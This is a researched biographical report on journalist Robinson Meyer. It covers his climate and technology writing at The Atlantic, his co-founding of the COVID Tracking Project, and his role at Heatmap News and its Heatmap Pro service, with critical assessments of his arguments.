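# Robinson Meyer's career: The Atlantic, the COVID Tracking Project, Heatmap News and Shift Key

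## Who is Robinson Meyer, and what did he do at The Atlantic?

Robinson Meyer is an American journalist who covers climate change, energy and technology. He wrote for The Atlantic for about a decade. While there, he co-founded the COVID Tracking Project, the volunteer effort that compiled US state data on COVID-19 from March 2020 to March 2021. As of late 2026, he holds three posts. Climate One's *Robinson Meyer*, a speaker profile from a climate discussion program, lists him as founding executive editor of Heatmap News, a publication about the energy transition and decarbonization (cutting an economy's carbon dioxide emissions, mainly by replacing fossil fuels); host of its podcast, Shift Key; and contributing Opinion writer at The New York Times.

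### From technology to climate

Biographies of Meyer give different starting dates for his time at The Atlantic, mostly because some count from his first writing for the magazine and others from his employment. The Aspen Ideas Festival says he first wrote for it in 2011. *Robinson Meyer*, a profile on The Org, a site that compiles company staff charts, lists him as an employee of the magazine from August 2013, the year he finished a music degree at Northwestern University. Both dates can be right, since he may have written for the magazine as a student before it hired him.

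He first covered technology, as an associate editor. Nextgov's *Robinson Meyer*, an archive of the Atlantic articles that this government-technology site republished, includes pieces on Twitter's doubled character limit, Google's exit from the satellite business, and whether Facebook could have caught advertisers who targeted antisemites. In one interview, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the magazine that he would not resign. Several of the articles are about satellites, an early connection to Meyer's later subject, because the companies that photograph the Earth also measure what is happening to it.

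Meyer turned to climate in September 2015, when he started a weekly newsletter called Not Doomed Yet. He explained why in an interview for Nieman Lab's *Climate change is depressing and horrible* (2015). He thought much climate coverage went straight to the worst case, handled time and scale badly, and drove off readers who might otherwise have stayed with the subject. He also thought that news sites' usual formats, short posts for events and long features for trends, suited climate change poorly. It consists of trends that run for decades, such as the closing of coal plants or the falling price of renewable energy, and a single feature is little use to someone who arrives a year later. A newsletter could follow a few of these trends from week to week.

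Each issue's section on long-run trends opened with the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. One week's reading was 398.51 parts per million, up from 395.84 a year earlier and 376.93 ten years earlier. Meyer noted that current efforts would not show up in that number for about a decade, but he printed it to keep his own attention on it. The email list was small, somewhere in the thousands, though The Atlantic also published every issue on its website.

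The Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) made Meyer a visiting fellow in journalism. The Org dates the fellowship from September 2019 to June 2021. EPIC's announcement credits him with six years as a staff writer, the last four of them on climate, which would mean he started in 2013 and moved to climate in 2015. Those years fit the other evidence, but the job title does not. Nieman Lab called him an associate editor in November 2015, as did SatSummit's *Robinson Meyer* (2017), a conference biography. EPIC probably counted all his years on the staff, in which case he became a staff writer between 2017 and 2019.

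In his statement on the fellowship, Meyer praised the institute's economists for their data work, and for understanding both the urgency of cutting carbon pollution and "the ennobling importance of energy in people's lives". He took a similar view of energy in his longer articles over the next few years, treating it as something people need more of, in a cleaner form, and writing more about factories and loans than about personal restraint.

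Meyer was among the first winners of the SEAL Award for environmental journalism, in 2017, and later won it again. In 2021 the American Society of Magazine Editors gave him its NEXT Award for journalists under 30.

### Planet and The Weekly Planet

In October 2020 The Atlantic opened a climate section called Planet. Climate One and the Aspen Ideas Festival name Meyer as a co-founder. MediaPost's *'Atlantic' Launches 'Planet,' MSNBC Creates Opinion Section* describes him as the section's anchor, with writers from across the newsroom contributing. The opening articles fit this description. Goldberg (2020), the magazine's editor in chief, announced an introduction by Meyer, as lead climate reporter, and pieces by other writers on heat as a human-rights issue and on the health risks of gas stoves.

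In that introduction, Meyer promised to cover climate change "in the present tense", as a force already affecting business, culture and daily life. The pandemic had shaped the idea. He told Ahmed (2020), in *The Atlantic launches newsletter on climate journalism*, that to cover the pandemic well, reporters had to think about politics, the economy and behavior together, not just how the virus worked. He thought the experience had trained journalists to cover climate change in the same broad way.

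Meyer's newsletter for the section, The Weekly Planet, first went out on October 20, 2020, and then every Tuesday. Its tone was more eager than that of Not Doomed Yet, which had been cheerful in a slightly defensive way. Rendle's *The Weekly Planet* quotes Meyer's opening statement, where he admits that colleagues thought his job was depressing and calls the effort to understand and fight climate change "the most thrilling tale of our time".

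Meyer treated climate change as a present problem most literally in two articles from the summer of 2021. "Nowhere Is Ready for This Heat", written during that year's heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, argues that infrastructure across the whole country, not only in the Northwest, was designed for a climate that no longer exists. The article appears in the archive of his work at Route Fifty, a site for state and local officials. In a companion piece on Hurricane Ida, he argued that cities do not have enough time to evacuate ahead of such a storm. Both articles concern adaptation, meaning how to live with warming that has already happened. Most of his larger arguments at the magazine were about how to reduce emissions.

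### The green vortex

On June 16, 2021, Meyer published the essay *How the U.S. made progress on climate change without ever passing a bill* (2021). President Obama's 2009 climate bill never got through Congress, but by 2021 the United States was hitting key emissions targets from that bill, according to Sappenfield's (2021) summary of the essay in *How a ‘green vortex’ can supercharge climate action*, written for The Christian Science Monitor. Meyer attributed the cuts to what he called the "green vortex", a loop in which policy, technology and business interest push one another along.

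The loop starts when a government, American or foreign, pays for or requires a technology that cannot yet compete on price. Companies respond by building more of it and get better at building it, which Meyer calls "practice makes improvement", and costs fall. He credits this effect with making semiconductors, solar panels and electric vehicles cheaper over the preceding five years or so. Once the price is low enough, the product sells with little or no help, and the sales pay for more production, which lowers costs again.

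The loop then affects politics. A carmaker that has invested billions of dollars in battery plants has less reason to fight a rule against emissions than a carmaker that makes only gasoline engines, and it may do better under a strict rule than a lax one. So companies come to support deeper carbon cuts, the next policy meets less resistance, and the cycle starts again from a higher level.

Greg Nemet, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Meyer that policy makers had dithered since 1988 while the technologies progressed steadily in the background. Nemet gave most of the credit to foreign industrial policy, and some to American tax rebates and California's economic planning. This explains how a country could benefit from the loop while its own legislature did very little.

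Nina Kelsey, a professor of international affairs, told Meyer for the essay that people spend a lot of energy persuading others what they ought to do about climate change. She thought speeding up the loop would be more effective. Policy analysts call a similar idea a "green spiral." The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, recommends using public investment and standards to start one, which it says requires a durable bipartisan coalition.

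The vortex probably explains less of the fall in American emissions than the essay's framing implies. A few months earlier, The Economist (2021) had attributed the cleaner power supply over the same decade mainly to natural gas. Coal's share of US electricity fell from 45% in 2010 to 19% in 2020, and gas made up most of the difference. Gas is itself a fossil fuel, and it needed no coalition of clean-energy companies to displace coal, because drilling had made it cheap. Cheap gas can even slow the vortex by drawing investment away from wind and solar. Meyer knew this pattern well, having reported that coal use fell a record 18% in 2019 while emissions from the rest of the economy barely moved.

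The Economist's own account partly supports Meyer, because it describes wind and solar installations soaring as states imposed mandates for clean power. This is the vortex he described, though it accounts for a smaller share of the total drop in emissions. His claims about cost also stand whether or not the vortex was what met the 2009 targets, since solar panels and batteries did get cheaper as manufacturers made more of them. The essay explains why clean technology became affordable better than it explains one decade's emissions figures.

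The Inflation Reduction Act, a US law enacted in August 2022, was a harder test of the political half of the theory. It subsidized clean energy and electric vehicles, largely through tax credits. On Meyer's account, a subsidy of that size should have created companies with a strong interest in defending it. Three years later, the country reversed course, according to Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern's business school. Early in Donald Trump's second term, the reporters Bittle and Teirstein had identified as a weakness that the public was barely aware President Biden had done anything on climate.

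Falling costs are hard to undo, but the business support that is supposed to follow them arrives more slowly, and in this case it was not strong enough to save the policy. A defender of the vortex could reasonably answer that three years is very little time, since solar power needed decades of subsidy in several countries, and that the loop had run before without help from Congress. Neither point disputes that the support was too weak in this case. Meyer has kept returning to the subject, and he discussed the lessons of the act, among other topics, on the energy podcast Volts in 2026.

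### Why the factory matters

If technologies improve through production, then a country that invents things and builds them elsewhere gives away much of the benefit. Meyer took up this problem later in the summer of 2021, in The Atlantic's *The Bill That Could Truly, Actually Bring Back U.S. Manufacturing* (2021). His main example is Cadenza Innovation, a Connecticut company whose founder, the Swedish chemist Christina Lampe-Onnerud, had designed a lithium-ion battery much less likely to explode. Cadenza had federal research money, but in 2018 it licensed the design to BAK Power, a Chinese conglomerate, for mass production. Meyer found at least two other leading American battery companies that had recently licensed their work to Chinese firms or sold themselves outright.

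He calls the cause the "manufacturing gap". Washington funds research generously when a product is decades from market, but its support drops just as the product is ready for a factory, and private lenders do not replace it. Jonas Nahm, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies clean-energy industries, told him that American finance is bad at funding long-term projects with modest returns, and that even a brilliant engineer would struggle to raise the $3 billion for a new battery line. Local banks once made such loans to established firms, but national chains have bought many of those banks.

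The remedy in the article was a bill from a group of moderate Democratic senators, led by Chris Coons of Delaware. It would have chartered an Industrial Finance Corporation, a government-owned bank that could make long-term loans, buy shares in companies and guarantee purchases. The United States already had such a bank for investments abroad, so, as Meyer put it, the government could finance an electric-vehicle factory in Slovenia but not in South Dakota. He thought the new bank could also help a steelmaker replace a coal-fired furnace with an electric one, an investment that might pay off over decades and that almost no commercial bank would finance.

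Meyer openly endorsed the bank here, calling it "a great idea and a first-rate climate policy". His evidence is thin for such a strong endorsement, consisting of one company's story and interviews with people who mostly share the diagnosis. Nahm had not heard of the bill until Meyer texted it to him. Meyer answers the rival explanation, that American labor and energy cost too much, in two sentences, noting that rich European countries still have factories and that US electricity is cheaper than China's. That shows high wages do not rule out manufacturing in general, but it leaves open whether they ruled it out for batteries. Meyer hoped Democrats would put the bank into their big budget bill, but the one that eventually passed, the Inflation Reduction Act, did not create one.

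### Carbon removal and the last year at the magazine

In April 2022 Meyer reported on a group of companies that wanted to start the same kind of learning in carbon removal, an industry that hardly existed. Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it permanently. Frontier, a new company owned by the payments firm Stripe, had promised to buy $925 million of it over eight years, with money from Stripe, Google, Meta, Shopify and others. Meyer's report, *We’ve Never Seen a Carbon-Removal Plan Like This Before* (2022), describes how far the industry had to go. According to even the lowest estimates from the UN's climate panel, holding warming to 1.5°C would require removing more than a billion tons a year. Nan Ransohoff, who ran Frontier, said that people had permanently removed only thousands of tons in total.

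Frontier's tool was an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product before it exists so that someone will take the risk of developing it. Meyer traces the idea to medicine, where donors pledged $1.5 billion in 2010 for a pneumococcal vaccine. Frontier would pay some start-ups up front, with no way to recover the money if they failed to deliver. It would sign offtake agreements with others, which are contracts to buy a set amount of carbon removal once it was available. Those start-ups could show the agreement to a bank as proof of a future customer.

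The most interesting part of the article is about price. Stripe had already paid anything from $75 to $2,052 per ton of carbon removed, and Frontier did not plan to look only for the cheapest offer. Meyer defends this by comparing how the US government bought computer chips and solar panels. In the 1950s and 1960s it bought the fastest chips at almost any price, so a small firm with an odd new method could break even on a handful of sales, and the industry flourished. In the 1970s it tried something similar with solar panels but in effect bought the cheapest, and the manufacturers undercut one another until few remained. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect. Faster chips gave the buyer something extra for the money, whereas a $2,000 ton of removed carbon helps the climate no more than a $75 one, so the high price makes sense only if it leads to a cheaper method later.

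Meyer reported the pledge's limits. Ransohoff told him that it was about 30 times the size of the 2021 market but still 1,000 times too small for 2050, and that governments would eventually have to pay for most removal. Frontier has since grown. Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* gives a target date of 2040 and lists newer members such as Anthropic and JPMorgan Chase. The market still depends on a few corporate buyers, and Meyer discussed Microsoft's retreat from it on Volts in 2026.

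That spring he also wrote a less hopeful piece about the climate movement's plans. In *Has the Rug Been Pulled Out From Under Environmentalists?*, Dawid (2022) reports that Meyer argued the Green New Deal and President Biden's Build Back Better plan both rested on a diagnosis of the 2010s economy that was going out of date. War in Europe had set off an energy crisis, and Americans were paying very high prices for fuel. Congress passed a smaller version of Biden's plan that August as the Inflation Reduction Act, and the name suggests that its sponsors had also noticed the economy had changed.

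Meyer left for Heatmap a few months later. The Org dates his job there from December 2022 but lists him at The Atlantic until June 2023, the month he began contributing to The New York Times. It lists him at the magazine as both staff writer and contributing writer, so he most likely gave up the staff job around the end of 2022 and remained a contributing writer for another six months. The Org's profile is third-party, so the exact months are less certain than the order of events.

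## How did the COVID Tracking Project work, and what was Meyer's part in it?

The COVID Tracking Project grew out of an article. In early March 2020, Meyer was covering climate for The Atlantic and had been talking with fellow staff writer Alexis Madrigal about how little coronavirus testing the country seemed to have done. On the evening of March 4, he phoned Madrigal. According to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), he asked Madrigal to imagine that they covered the Army Corps of Engineers and that Hurricane Katrina was five days away. He pointed out that the United States had no national figure for testing. They drafted a form letter, divided the states between them, and spent the night writing to health departments and searching their websites.

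Through February, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had published a count of people tested, which stood at 472 on February 29. The agency then stopped updating it, and explained on March 3 that states were doing so much of the testing that its own figures would no longer represent the country. Without that count, nobody could interpret the number of confirmed cases, which was then about 150. That number would suggest a large hidden outbreak if labs had tested only a few hundred people, but a small one if they had tested hundreds of thousands.

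Meyer and Madrigal published their answer on March 6 in The Atlantic's *The Strongest Evidence Yet That America Is Botching Coronavirus Testing* (2020). They could verify that 1,895 people had been tested, about 10% of whom tested positive. Most labs then needed two specimens from each patient, so when a state gave its daily capacity in specimens, the reporters divided by two to get the number of people.

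The count was certainly too low, because some states' latest figures were days old and New Jersey, Texas and Louisiana had not shared a total. But California, which had tested more people than any other state, reported only 516, so a few missing states could not have changed the total much. Vice President Mike Pence had promised that roughly 1.5 million tests would be available that week. South Korea had tested more than 66,650 people within a week of its first case of community transmission.

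### From a spreadsheet to a daily count

Moments after the story appeared, Madrigal heard from Jeff Hammerbacher, a data scientist he had known at Harvard who had started Facebook's data team. "Hey, did you guys use my spreadsheet for this?" Hammerbacher asked, as he recalled in BloombergQuint's *Data Heroes of Covid Tracking Project Are Still Filling U.S. Government Void*. They had not known it existed. Their own sheet was a snapshot, full of quotes from officials, while Hammerbacher had recorded each state's count every afternoon for several days, with notes on the quirks in the numbers. When they merged the two, his version became the framework.

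The founders soon needed help and circulated a document asking for volunteers. Erin Kissane, an editor in Oregon and a friend of Meyer's, was the first to sign up. She became managing editor within about a week and counts as the fourth co-founder. They all expected the work to last a week or two, until the CDC published its own figures.

The COVID Tracking Project lasted a year. Every afternoon, volunteers visited the official websites of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories, and typed what they found into a shared spreadsheet. A "checker" made the first pass, a "double-checker" reviewed it, and experienced staff settled the ambiguous cases. By November 2020 the team was collecting almost 800 data points a day. The project said in its FAQ that the daily work took about three hours and that it released the results between about 5:30 and 7 p.m. Eastern time.

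The project had automated tools but relied mainly on people, because states kept changing what they published and where. Some figures appeared only in PDFs or in livestreamed press conferences. In October 2020, a Bloomberg Businessweek reporter watched volunteers on a shift search for Hawaii's hospital numbers and eventually find them in the lieutenant governor's Instagram stories.

The project mainly tracked tests, cases, hospitalizations and deaths. Hospital figures included patients in intensive care and on ventilators where states reported them. NYU's catalog entry, *The COVID Tracking Project*, also lists two companion datasets, one on cases and deaths by race and ethnicity and another on long-term care facilities. In April the project began grading each state on how complete its reporting was. Only 10 states earned an A or A+ at first, but 40 states and territories had done so by November.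 The grades probably helped, though officials were also hearing from reporters and had more time to build their systems.

Sources give different numbers of volunteers, largely because they count different things. CJR found about 65 in the project's first weeks. By November there were 300 active volunteers and 30 paid staff. Meyer and Madrigal wrote of more than 550 contributors over the year, while UCSF, the California university that keeps the project's archive, counts over 800 volunteers and staff. The Atlantic gave legal, technical and communications support and passed on $1.42 million in foundation donations, but otherwise left the project alone.

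Anyone could download the COVID Tracking Project's data, and newsrooms, Johns Hopkins University and the White House used it. On its closing page, *Our Analysis*, the project counted citations in more than 1,000 academic papers and 7,700 news stories.

### Two problems with the official numbers

In early May 2020, the CDC resumed publishing test counts, now for each state, without announcing it. In *The State and Federal Data on COVID-19 Testing Don’t Match Up* (2020), an article in The Atlantic, Meyer and Madrigal compared the CDC's figures with the states' own. Florida reported about 700,000 tests, but the CDC's count for the state was more than 919,000, or 31% higher. For each state, Meyer and Madrigal used whichever state figure was closest to the CDC's. Even so, the two counts differed by more than 10% in 22 states and by more than 25% in 13.

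Part of this had an innocent explanation. Some states counted the people tested, while the CDC counted every test, including repeats. But that would make the federal number higher, and in California it was about 18% lower. The CDC also received results directly from hospitals and private labs, and state governments might not have had those results.

The national totals did match the project's, so the state errors, which ran in both directions, must have largely canceled out. But a governor deciding whether to reopen a state still had two incompatible accounts of its testing.

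The CDC soon confirmed that it was mixing the results of two kinds of test, which was one cause of the Florida gap. A viral test looks for a current infection, while an antibody test looks for signs in the blood of a past one. Combining them distorts the positive rate, the share of tests that come back positive, which states were using to decide when to reopen.

Suppose a state runs 1,000 viral tests and 100 are positive, a rate of 10%. It then adds 1,000 antibody tests, of which 30 are positive. The combined figures are 130 positives in 2,000 tests, or 6.5%. The state appears to have doubled its testing and cut its positive rate by about a third, even though it hasn't tested any more people for the virus itself.

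Ashish Jha, a Harvard professor of global health, told Meyer and Madrigal that combining the two kinds of test would usually lower the positive rate, because antibody tests were meant for the general population and viral tests went mainly to people with symptoms. In The Atlantic's *‘How Could the CDC Make That Mistake?’* (2020), they reported that Pennsylvania, Texas, Georgia and Vermont were also combining results. Maine and Virginia had just stopped, and Virginia's governor had apologized.

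Several newsrooms share credit for this finding. NPR (2020) confirmed that WLRN, a Miami public radio station, was the first to report the CDC's mixing, as Meyer and Madrigal acknowledged. Local papers had exposed the practice in Texas and Georgia. The Atlantic story added Pennsylvania and Maine and gave a national account of why the practice mattered.

One piece of its evidence, the drop in the CDC's positive rate, is weaker than it looks. When the CDC changed its website to include tests of any type, it added 630,205 tests, about 8% of them positive, compared with 15% in its earlier total. Antibody tests could have lowered the rate, but so could a batch of new viral tests, since the project's own data put the recent national rate at about 6%. Meyer and Madrigal had better support for their claim that nobody could tell how much of the country's growth in testing was real until the big states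 separated viral from antibody results.

### What the project could not count, and what others did

The project had the same trouble with its own numbers, since it could publish only what states reported. Its "new deaths" for a given day were the deaths states had added to their totals since the day before, and many of those people had died weeks earlier. Weekends and holidays produced false dips followed by false spikes. The project therefore advised readers to use seven- or 14-day averages.

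Tests were even harder to add up. One state counted people, another specimens, and a third "encounters", meaning each day on which a person took a test. When the project changed the unit it used for just four states in September 2020, the national total rose by more than 2.1 million tests. The project refused to calculate positive rates because they depended so heavily on the unit, though Meyer and Madrigal had quoted a national rate in their May article, before it took this position publicly. It also dropped its national count of recoveries after finding that states had no common definition of "recovered", and warned that its grades measured whether a state's data were complete, not whether they were accurate.

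The COVID Tracking Project was one of several national counts. Johns Hopkins launched its global map in the same week that the virus was confirmed in the United States, PBS NewsHour reported. The New York Times and USAFacts also tracked cases and deaths, down to the county level, which the project did not attempt. Admirers have nonetheless sometimes called the project's dataset the country's only one. Meyer's interview on the podcast Policy Punchline was titled *How Four Young Journalists Outdid the CDC*, and the title went on to credit them with "America's Only Covid Dataset". It was also wrong to call all four journalists, because Hammerbacher was not one.

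A narrower claim holds up much better, that the COVID Tracking Project was probably the only comprehensive, human-checked count of US testing from March until the CDC's new site in May. The project called the Johns Hopkins tracker excellent but said such trackers focused on cases and deaths, whereas it had started in order to count tests. Other sites used software to copy testing figures from the web, but Kissane knew of no other site that had people check them. In May 2020, Meyer and Madrigal called the project the "only reliable source" for national testing data. A year later they called it, less sweepingly, "one of the only" pandemic-data sources.

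### Why collection stopped

The project collected its last daily figures on March 7, 2021, exactly a year after its first. By then it had recorded more than 363 million tests, 28 million cases and 515,148 deaths. Kissane and Madrigal had asked themselves every few months whether they could stop. In a February post quoted in Axios' *Popular independent COVID tracker officially ends daily updates* (2021), they said they now saw persuasive evidence that federal agencies were able and willing to do the job. The government was publishing hospital data, a vaccine tracker and county-level testing figures. They argued that compiling national statistics had always been the government's responsibility.

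They stopped even though they did not think the federal data were fixed. At least five states still had badly incomplete testing figures, and in some states 80% of tests were missing from the federal dataset. But they judged that volunteers should not do this work indefinitely and that the government could close the remaining gaps. Johns Hopkins, which had relied on the project for testing data, began compiling its own, according to Campus Technology's *Johns Hopkins Now Compiling U.S. COVID Testing Data* (2021).

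### "Why the Pandemic Experts Failed"

A week after the last update, Meyer and Madrigal described what they had learned in The Atlantic's *Why the Pandemic Experts Failed* (2021). They argued that the government's early lack of data was the decisive failure in the catastrophe. The country had plenty of pandemic plans, many of which called for decisions based on data, but they assumed the data would exist. Data has to be produced, and a test result passes through a lab machine, several people, a keyboard and a chain of private computer systems before it reaches a government database. Each state had arranged these steps differently. Early case counts were probably 10 or even 20 times too small.

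They also argued that officials misread the data they had by treating it as a live view of the pandemic. State authorities typically learned of a death about 20 days after it happened, but they learned of a quarter of deaths in less than six days and another quarter after more than 45. Negative test results took longer to arrive than positive ones, which could make the positive rate look too high and keep schools closed.

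Their best example was from two weeks earlier. On March 1, 2021, Rochelle Walensky, the CDC's new director, warned that cases and deaths were rising and said new variants might be responsible. But deaths follow cases by about a month, and a month earlier cases had been falling steeply. Meyer and Madrigal attributed the rise to states working through backlogs of death certificates and to a winter storm that had interrupted reporting in Texas and elsewhere. Average daily deaths then fell by almost 25%. This is good evidence for their view that anyone using a number needs to know how it was produced.

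Their larger claim about the cause of the catastrophe is harder to accept. About 81,000 Americans had died by the time the CDC resumed its testing counts in May 2020. More than four-fifths of the deaths in the project's final total came later, when leaders had usable national figures from the project and increasingly from the government. January 2021 was the deadliest month to that point. Missing data can explain why the country failed to notice the first wave, but hardly why it did so badly in the winter. Politics, public behavior and the slow arrival of vaccines must account for a good deal of the catastrophe, even if the virus was much harder to contain once it had spread unseen and the later federal data still had serious flaws.

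The two also played down President Trump's role, writing that his incompetence slowed the response "but did not define it", and that the country's systems had largely worked as designed. But a month earlier, in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Why A Major COVID-19 Tracking Project Is Shutting Down* (2021), Madrigal had said the Trump administration actively suppressed some of the information it held. He also blamed the slow construction of federal data systems. Both explanations can be true, but deliberately suppressing data is a different kind of failure from making a plan without considering where its data would come from.

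### Meyer's share of the work

Meyer's clearest contribution came at the start, when he made the phone call, contacted about half the states and co-wrote the article that brought in Hammerbacher. He then reported with Madrigal on what the data showed, and helped write the essay that drew lessons from it.

Other people did most of the work on the daily count. Hammerbacher supplied the structure, Kissane managed the operation, and Madrigal usually spoke for the project in public. Volunteers and staff collected the data and did much of the analysis. Peter Walker designed the project's best-known graphic, a row of four charts showing tests, cases, hospitalizations and deaths. Kara Schechtman and Michal Mart led the research on reporting delays that the 2021 essay relies on. Meyer also had other work, including The Atlantic's new climate section and its newsletter from October 2020.

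Bloomberg Businessweek put him on its Bloomberg 50 list that year, according to Climate One. Bloomberg (2020) described those on the list as people who had changed global business in measurable ways. He was presumably chosen for the tracking project, which the magazine had profiled a few weeks earlier.

It is unclear how much Meyer did day to day after the first weeks. The project's closing page just lists him among the volunteers. He recorded an oral history on March 26, 2021, but the archive guide, *COVID Tracking Project records* (Duryee and Miller, 2023), lists it as closed until 2102. The interviews with Madrigal, Kissane and Hammerbacher are already public.

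## What part did Meyer play in starting Heatmap News, and what has it become?

Meyer joined Heatmap News as "founding executive editor" before it launched in March 2023, but he did not start the company. Axios' *The Week alums launch climate news startup with $4M Series A funding* (2023) names three co-founders, all former executives of the news magazine The Week or its publisher. Nico Lauricella had been the magazine's editor in chief, Sara O'Connor its chief executive, and Randy Siegel the head of its parent company in North America.

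Lauricella has used a looser definition, counting Meyer among his "cofounders" in CJR's *Heatmap founder and EIC wants to do for climate what Wired did* (2023), an interview from the month of the launch. That is fair, because Meyer took the risk of joining before there was a product, but the launch coverage is a better guide to who set up the business. Equity did not distinguish the founders either, because Heatmap was giving it to all its employees.

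The venture firm Autumn Road Capital led a $4 million funding round that valued the company at $11.5 million, including the new money, so the round's investors bought about 35% of it.

### Why start another climate publication?

Lauricella wanted Heatmap to be a "second-read" publication, for people who had already seen the day's climate news elsewhere and wanted analysis. His model was Wired in the 1990s, which could go into more depth because it was written for readers who knew something about technology. He came to the subject partly through editing The Week's pandemic coverage, where he watched a science story become a story about business and politics. Meyer had learned much the same lesson from the pandemic when he helped start The Atlantic's climate section.

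Meyer told Axios that Heatmap would mostly publish in-depth articles on how climate change affects politics, the economy, culture and electric vehicles. In MediaPost's *Heatmap News, Digital Platform Devoted To Climate Change, Debuts*, he promised a tale of "visionaries, prospectors, merchants, and frauds". He had also promoted his Atlantic newsletter as a thrilling story, but most of the characters in this one were in business. According to Wikipedia's *Heatmap News*, his first article for the site described an era of "climate post-science", in which environmental scientists study what is happening to people as well as to the Earth.

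Lauricella told CJR that his writers all wanted emissions to fall as fast as possible, but he expected them to disagree and hoped to publish both sides of arguments such as whether the need for renewable energy should override conservation. Many of Heatmap's later articles, and its most expensive product, are about that conflict over land.

### How the company makes money

Heatmap began with eight full-time employees, all working remotely, and planned to sell only consumer subscriptions at first. Lauricella thought subscriptions brought in steadier money than advertising and meant writers would not have to chase clicks. He expected to run some ads but ruled out any from fossil fuel companies. By March 2024 the site had about 500,000 monthly readers, more than 50,000 newsletter subscribers and 12 full-time reporters.

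As of December 2026, a standard Heatmap membership costs $15 a month or $129 a year. In November, the company still advertised a lower price of $9.99 a month or $99 a year beside its articles. A "Supporter" membership costs $39 a month or $349 a year and also includes the company's polling on how Americans think and talk about climate and energy. Organizations can buy memberships in groups of ten or more.

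Meyer writes Heatmap Daily, a weekday digest. Members also get The Fight, Jael Holzman's weekly newsletter about local disputes over energy projects and data centers. Holzman hoped it would help resolve these disputes as well as explain them, according to MediaPost's *New Climate Newsletter 'The Fight' Launched By Heatmap News*. The first issue covered opposition to a large battery project in Acton, California.

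The company has gradually added data to its journalism. It had run two national polls by early 2024, and it surveys climate experts each year for its Insiders Survey. Heatmap also launched the Electricity Price Hub with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and CleanEcon. This free public site publishes monthly estimates of household electricity rates and bills for individual utilities. State averages would hide these differences, because households in the same state can have different utilities and pay very different prices.

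Heatmap's special report on cutting household emissions, "Decarbonize Your Life", won the 2025 National Magazine Award for service journalism. Jillian Goodman edited it. Heatmap (2023) had announced her hiring as deputy editor in a press release that also announced the hiring of a vice president of sales, who had once led marketing for the power and renewables division of Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm. Six months after that press release, the company had a product to sell to the energy industry.

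### Heatmap Pro and the industries it serves

Heatmap (2024) announced Heatmap Pro, its paid software and research service, on May 29, 2024. Lauricella said that many clean energy projects already had money and plans but failed because of permits or local opposition. Heatmap had interviewed developers and investors, then designed a tool to help them judge that risk when choosing a site or buying another company. The first version covered only clean energy, but the current one also covers data centers.

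Pro's staff follow local news and regularly phone all of the more than 3,100 counties in the United States to log contested projects, restrictive ordinances and moratoriums. A statistical model compares those disputes with projects that were built, using polling, politics, demographics, economics and environmental data, and produces an "Opposition Risk Score" for every county and zip code. A solar developer choosing between two equally sunny counties could use the scores to avoid the one more likely to refuse a permit, or to spend more time talking to residents there.

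Heatmap says its customers include large energy companies, infrastructure developers and nonprofit groups. On the service's sign-up page, it also names investors and community leaders as intended users. The page does not list a price, and prospective customers have to ask for a demonstration. Besides forecasts, Pro offers developers strategies for winning local support.

This creates a conflict of interest. Heatmap's reporters cover fights between developers and residents, while the company sells advice that helps developers win them. Reporters might hesitate to embarrass a customer, and residents might be reluctant to talk to a reporter whose employer is advising the other side.

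Heatmap came closest to stating a safeguard in the launch announcement, which promised Pro its own team of journalists. The existing newsroom would collaborate with them but still work mainly on the main site. This divides the work but doesn't make the two sides independent. A real firewall would also bar salespeople from influencing coverage and require Heatmap to tell readers when an article concerns a customer.

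Heatmap's newsroom and Heatmap Pro share interviews and data. One of Meyer's podcast interviews, with a former director of energy strategy at Meta, began as a webinar for Heatmap Pro. News articles also rely on Pro's data. One article cites it for the claim that most canceled data centers fail because they cannot get a local or state permit, and argues from this that a federal data center bill would leave the biggest obstacle in place. Sharing data gives readers information that few newsrooms could afford to collect, but it also makes the articles an advertisement for the product.

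Heatmap publishes news that developers dislike. On election night in November 2026, *If This Was a Data Center Election, Data Centers Lost* (2026) reported early signs of a rough result for AI infrastructure. This is limited evidence of independence, because bad news about local opposition makes developers need Pro. Heatmap may be more tempted to exaggerate the opposition than to play it down. *This Was Actually a Pretty Normal Week for Data Center Restrictions* (2026), published three days after the election, is better evidence. It reported that restrictions had risen by only 5% that week, when a more alarming headline would have been easy to write.

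### Meyer's reporting since 2023

Much of Meyer's work at Heatmap is about why it is hard to build things in the United States. In an article from the site's first weeks, he predicted that if Congress made any climate deal in 2023, it would probably be on permitting, because House Republicans wanted faster approvals too. He was proved right that June, when the deal on the federal debt limit set deadlines for environmental reviews, though for long-distance power lines it mainly ordered a study.

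Meyer's February 2024 New York Times column "China's Electric Vehicles Are Going to Hit Detroit Like a Wrecking Ball" argued that America's big carmakers were in more danger than their profits suggested. They depended on large trucks and SUVs, while companies such as BYD were making electric cars much more cheaply. Meyer thought trade barriers could give the American companies time, but that the companies would still have to learn to compete. He had shown the same concern with factory experience at The Atlantic, but now a Chinese competitor was already ahead. In 2023, Vox named him to its Future Perfect 50, which Climate One says recognizes people working on solutions to the world's biggest problems.

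#### SunZia

In 2024 Meyer published a long history of SunZia, a 550-mile power line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona and on toward California, asking why it had taken 18 years to start construction. His general answer was that a power line needs permission from every state, county, city and landowner along its route, whereas a gas pipeline needs permission from only one federal agency. This is slightly oversimplified, since states have blocked interstate pipelines by refusing them water permits, but power lines do face many more possible vetoes.

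The developers applied for a federal permit in 2008 and expected to open the line in 2013. But the government didn't finish its environmental study until that year, and the Pentagon then objected that the route passed too close to a missile range. The developers agreed to bury five miles of the line, at great expense, and won federal approval in 2015. In 2018, New Mexico's regulators rejected the plan for crossing the Rio Grande, where conservationists feared that the wires would kill sandhill cranes.

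A new company, Pattern Energy, got the project moving. It paid for research on how the cranes fly, planned lights that the birds could see, and bought a farm to turn into a crane reserve. It also proposed moving the line into a wildlife refuge, next to an existing power line. The new route avoided the largest flocks. It also avoided the missile range, so Pattern no longer had to bury any of the line. Audubon Southwest, a bird conservation group that had opposed the project, came to support it.

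The old route through Arizona's San Pedro Valley stayed in place, and two Native American tribes and two conservation groups sued. A federal judge had just dismissed the case when Meyer wrote about it. He asked one of the plaintiffs' leaders why a power line was unacceptable in a valley that already had a gas pipeline, and the man answered that the pipeline had no 200-foot towers.

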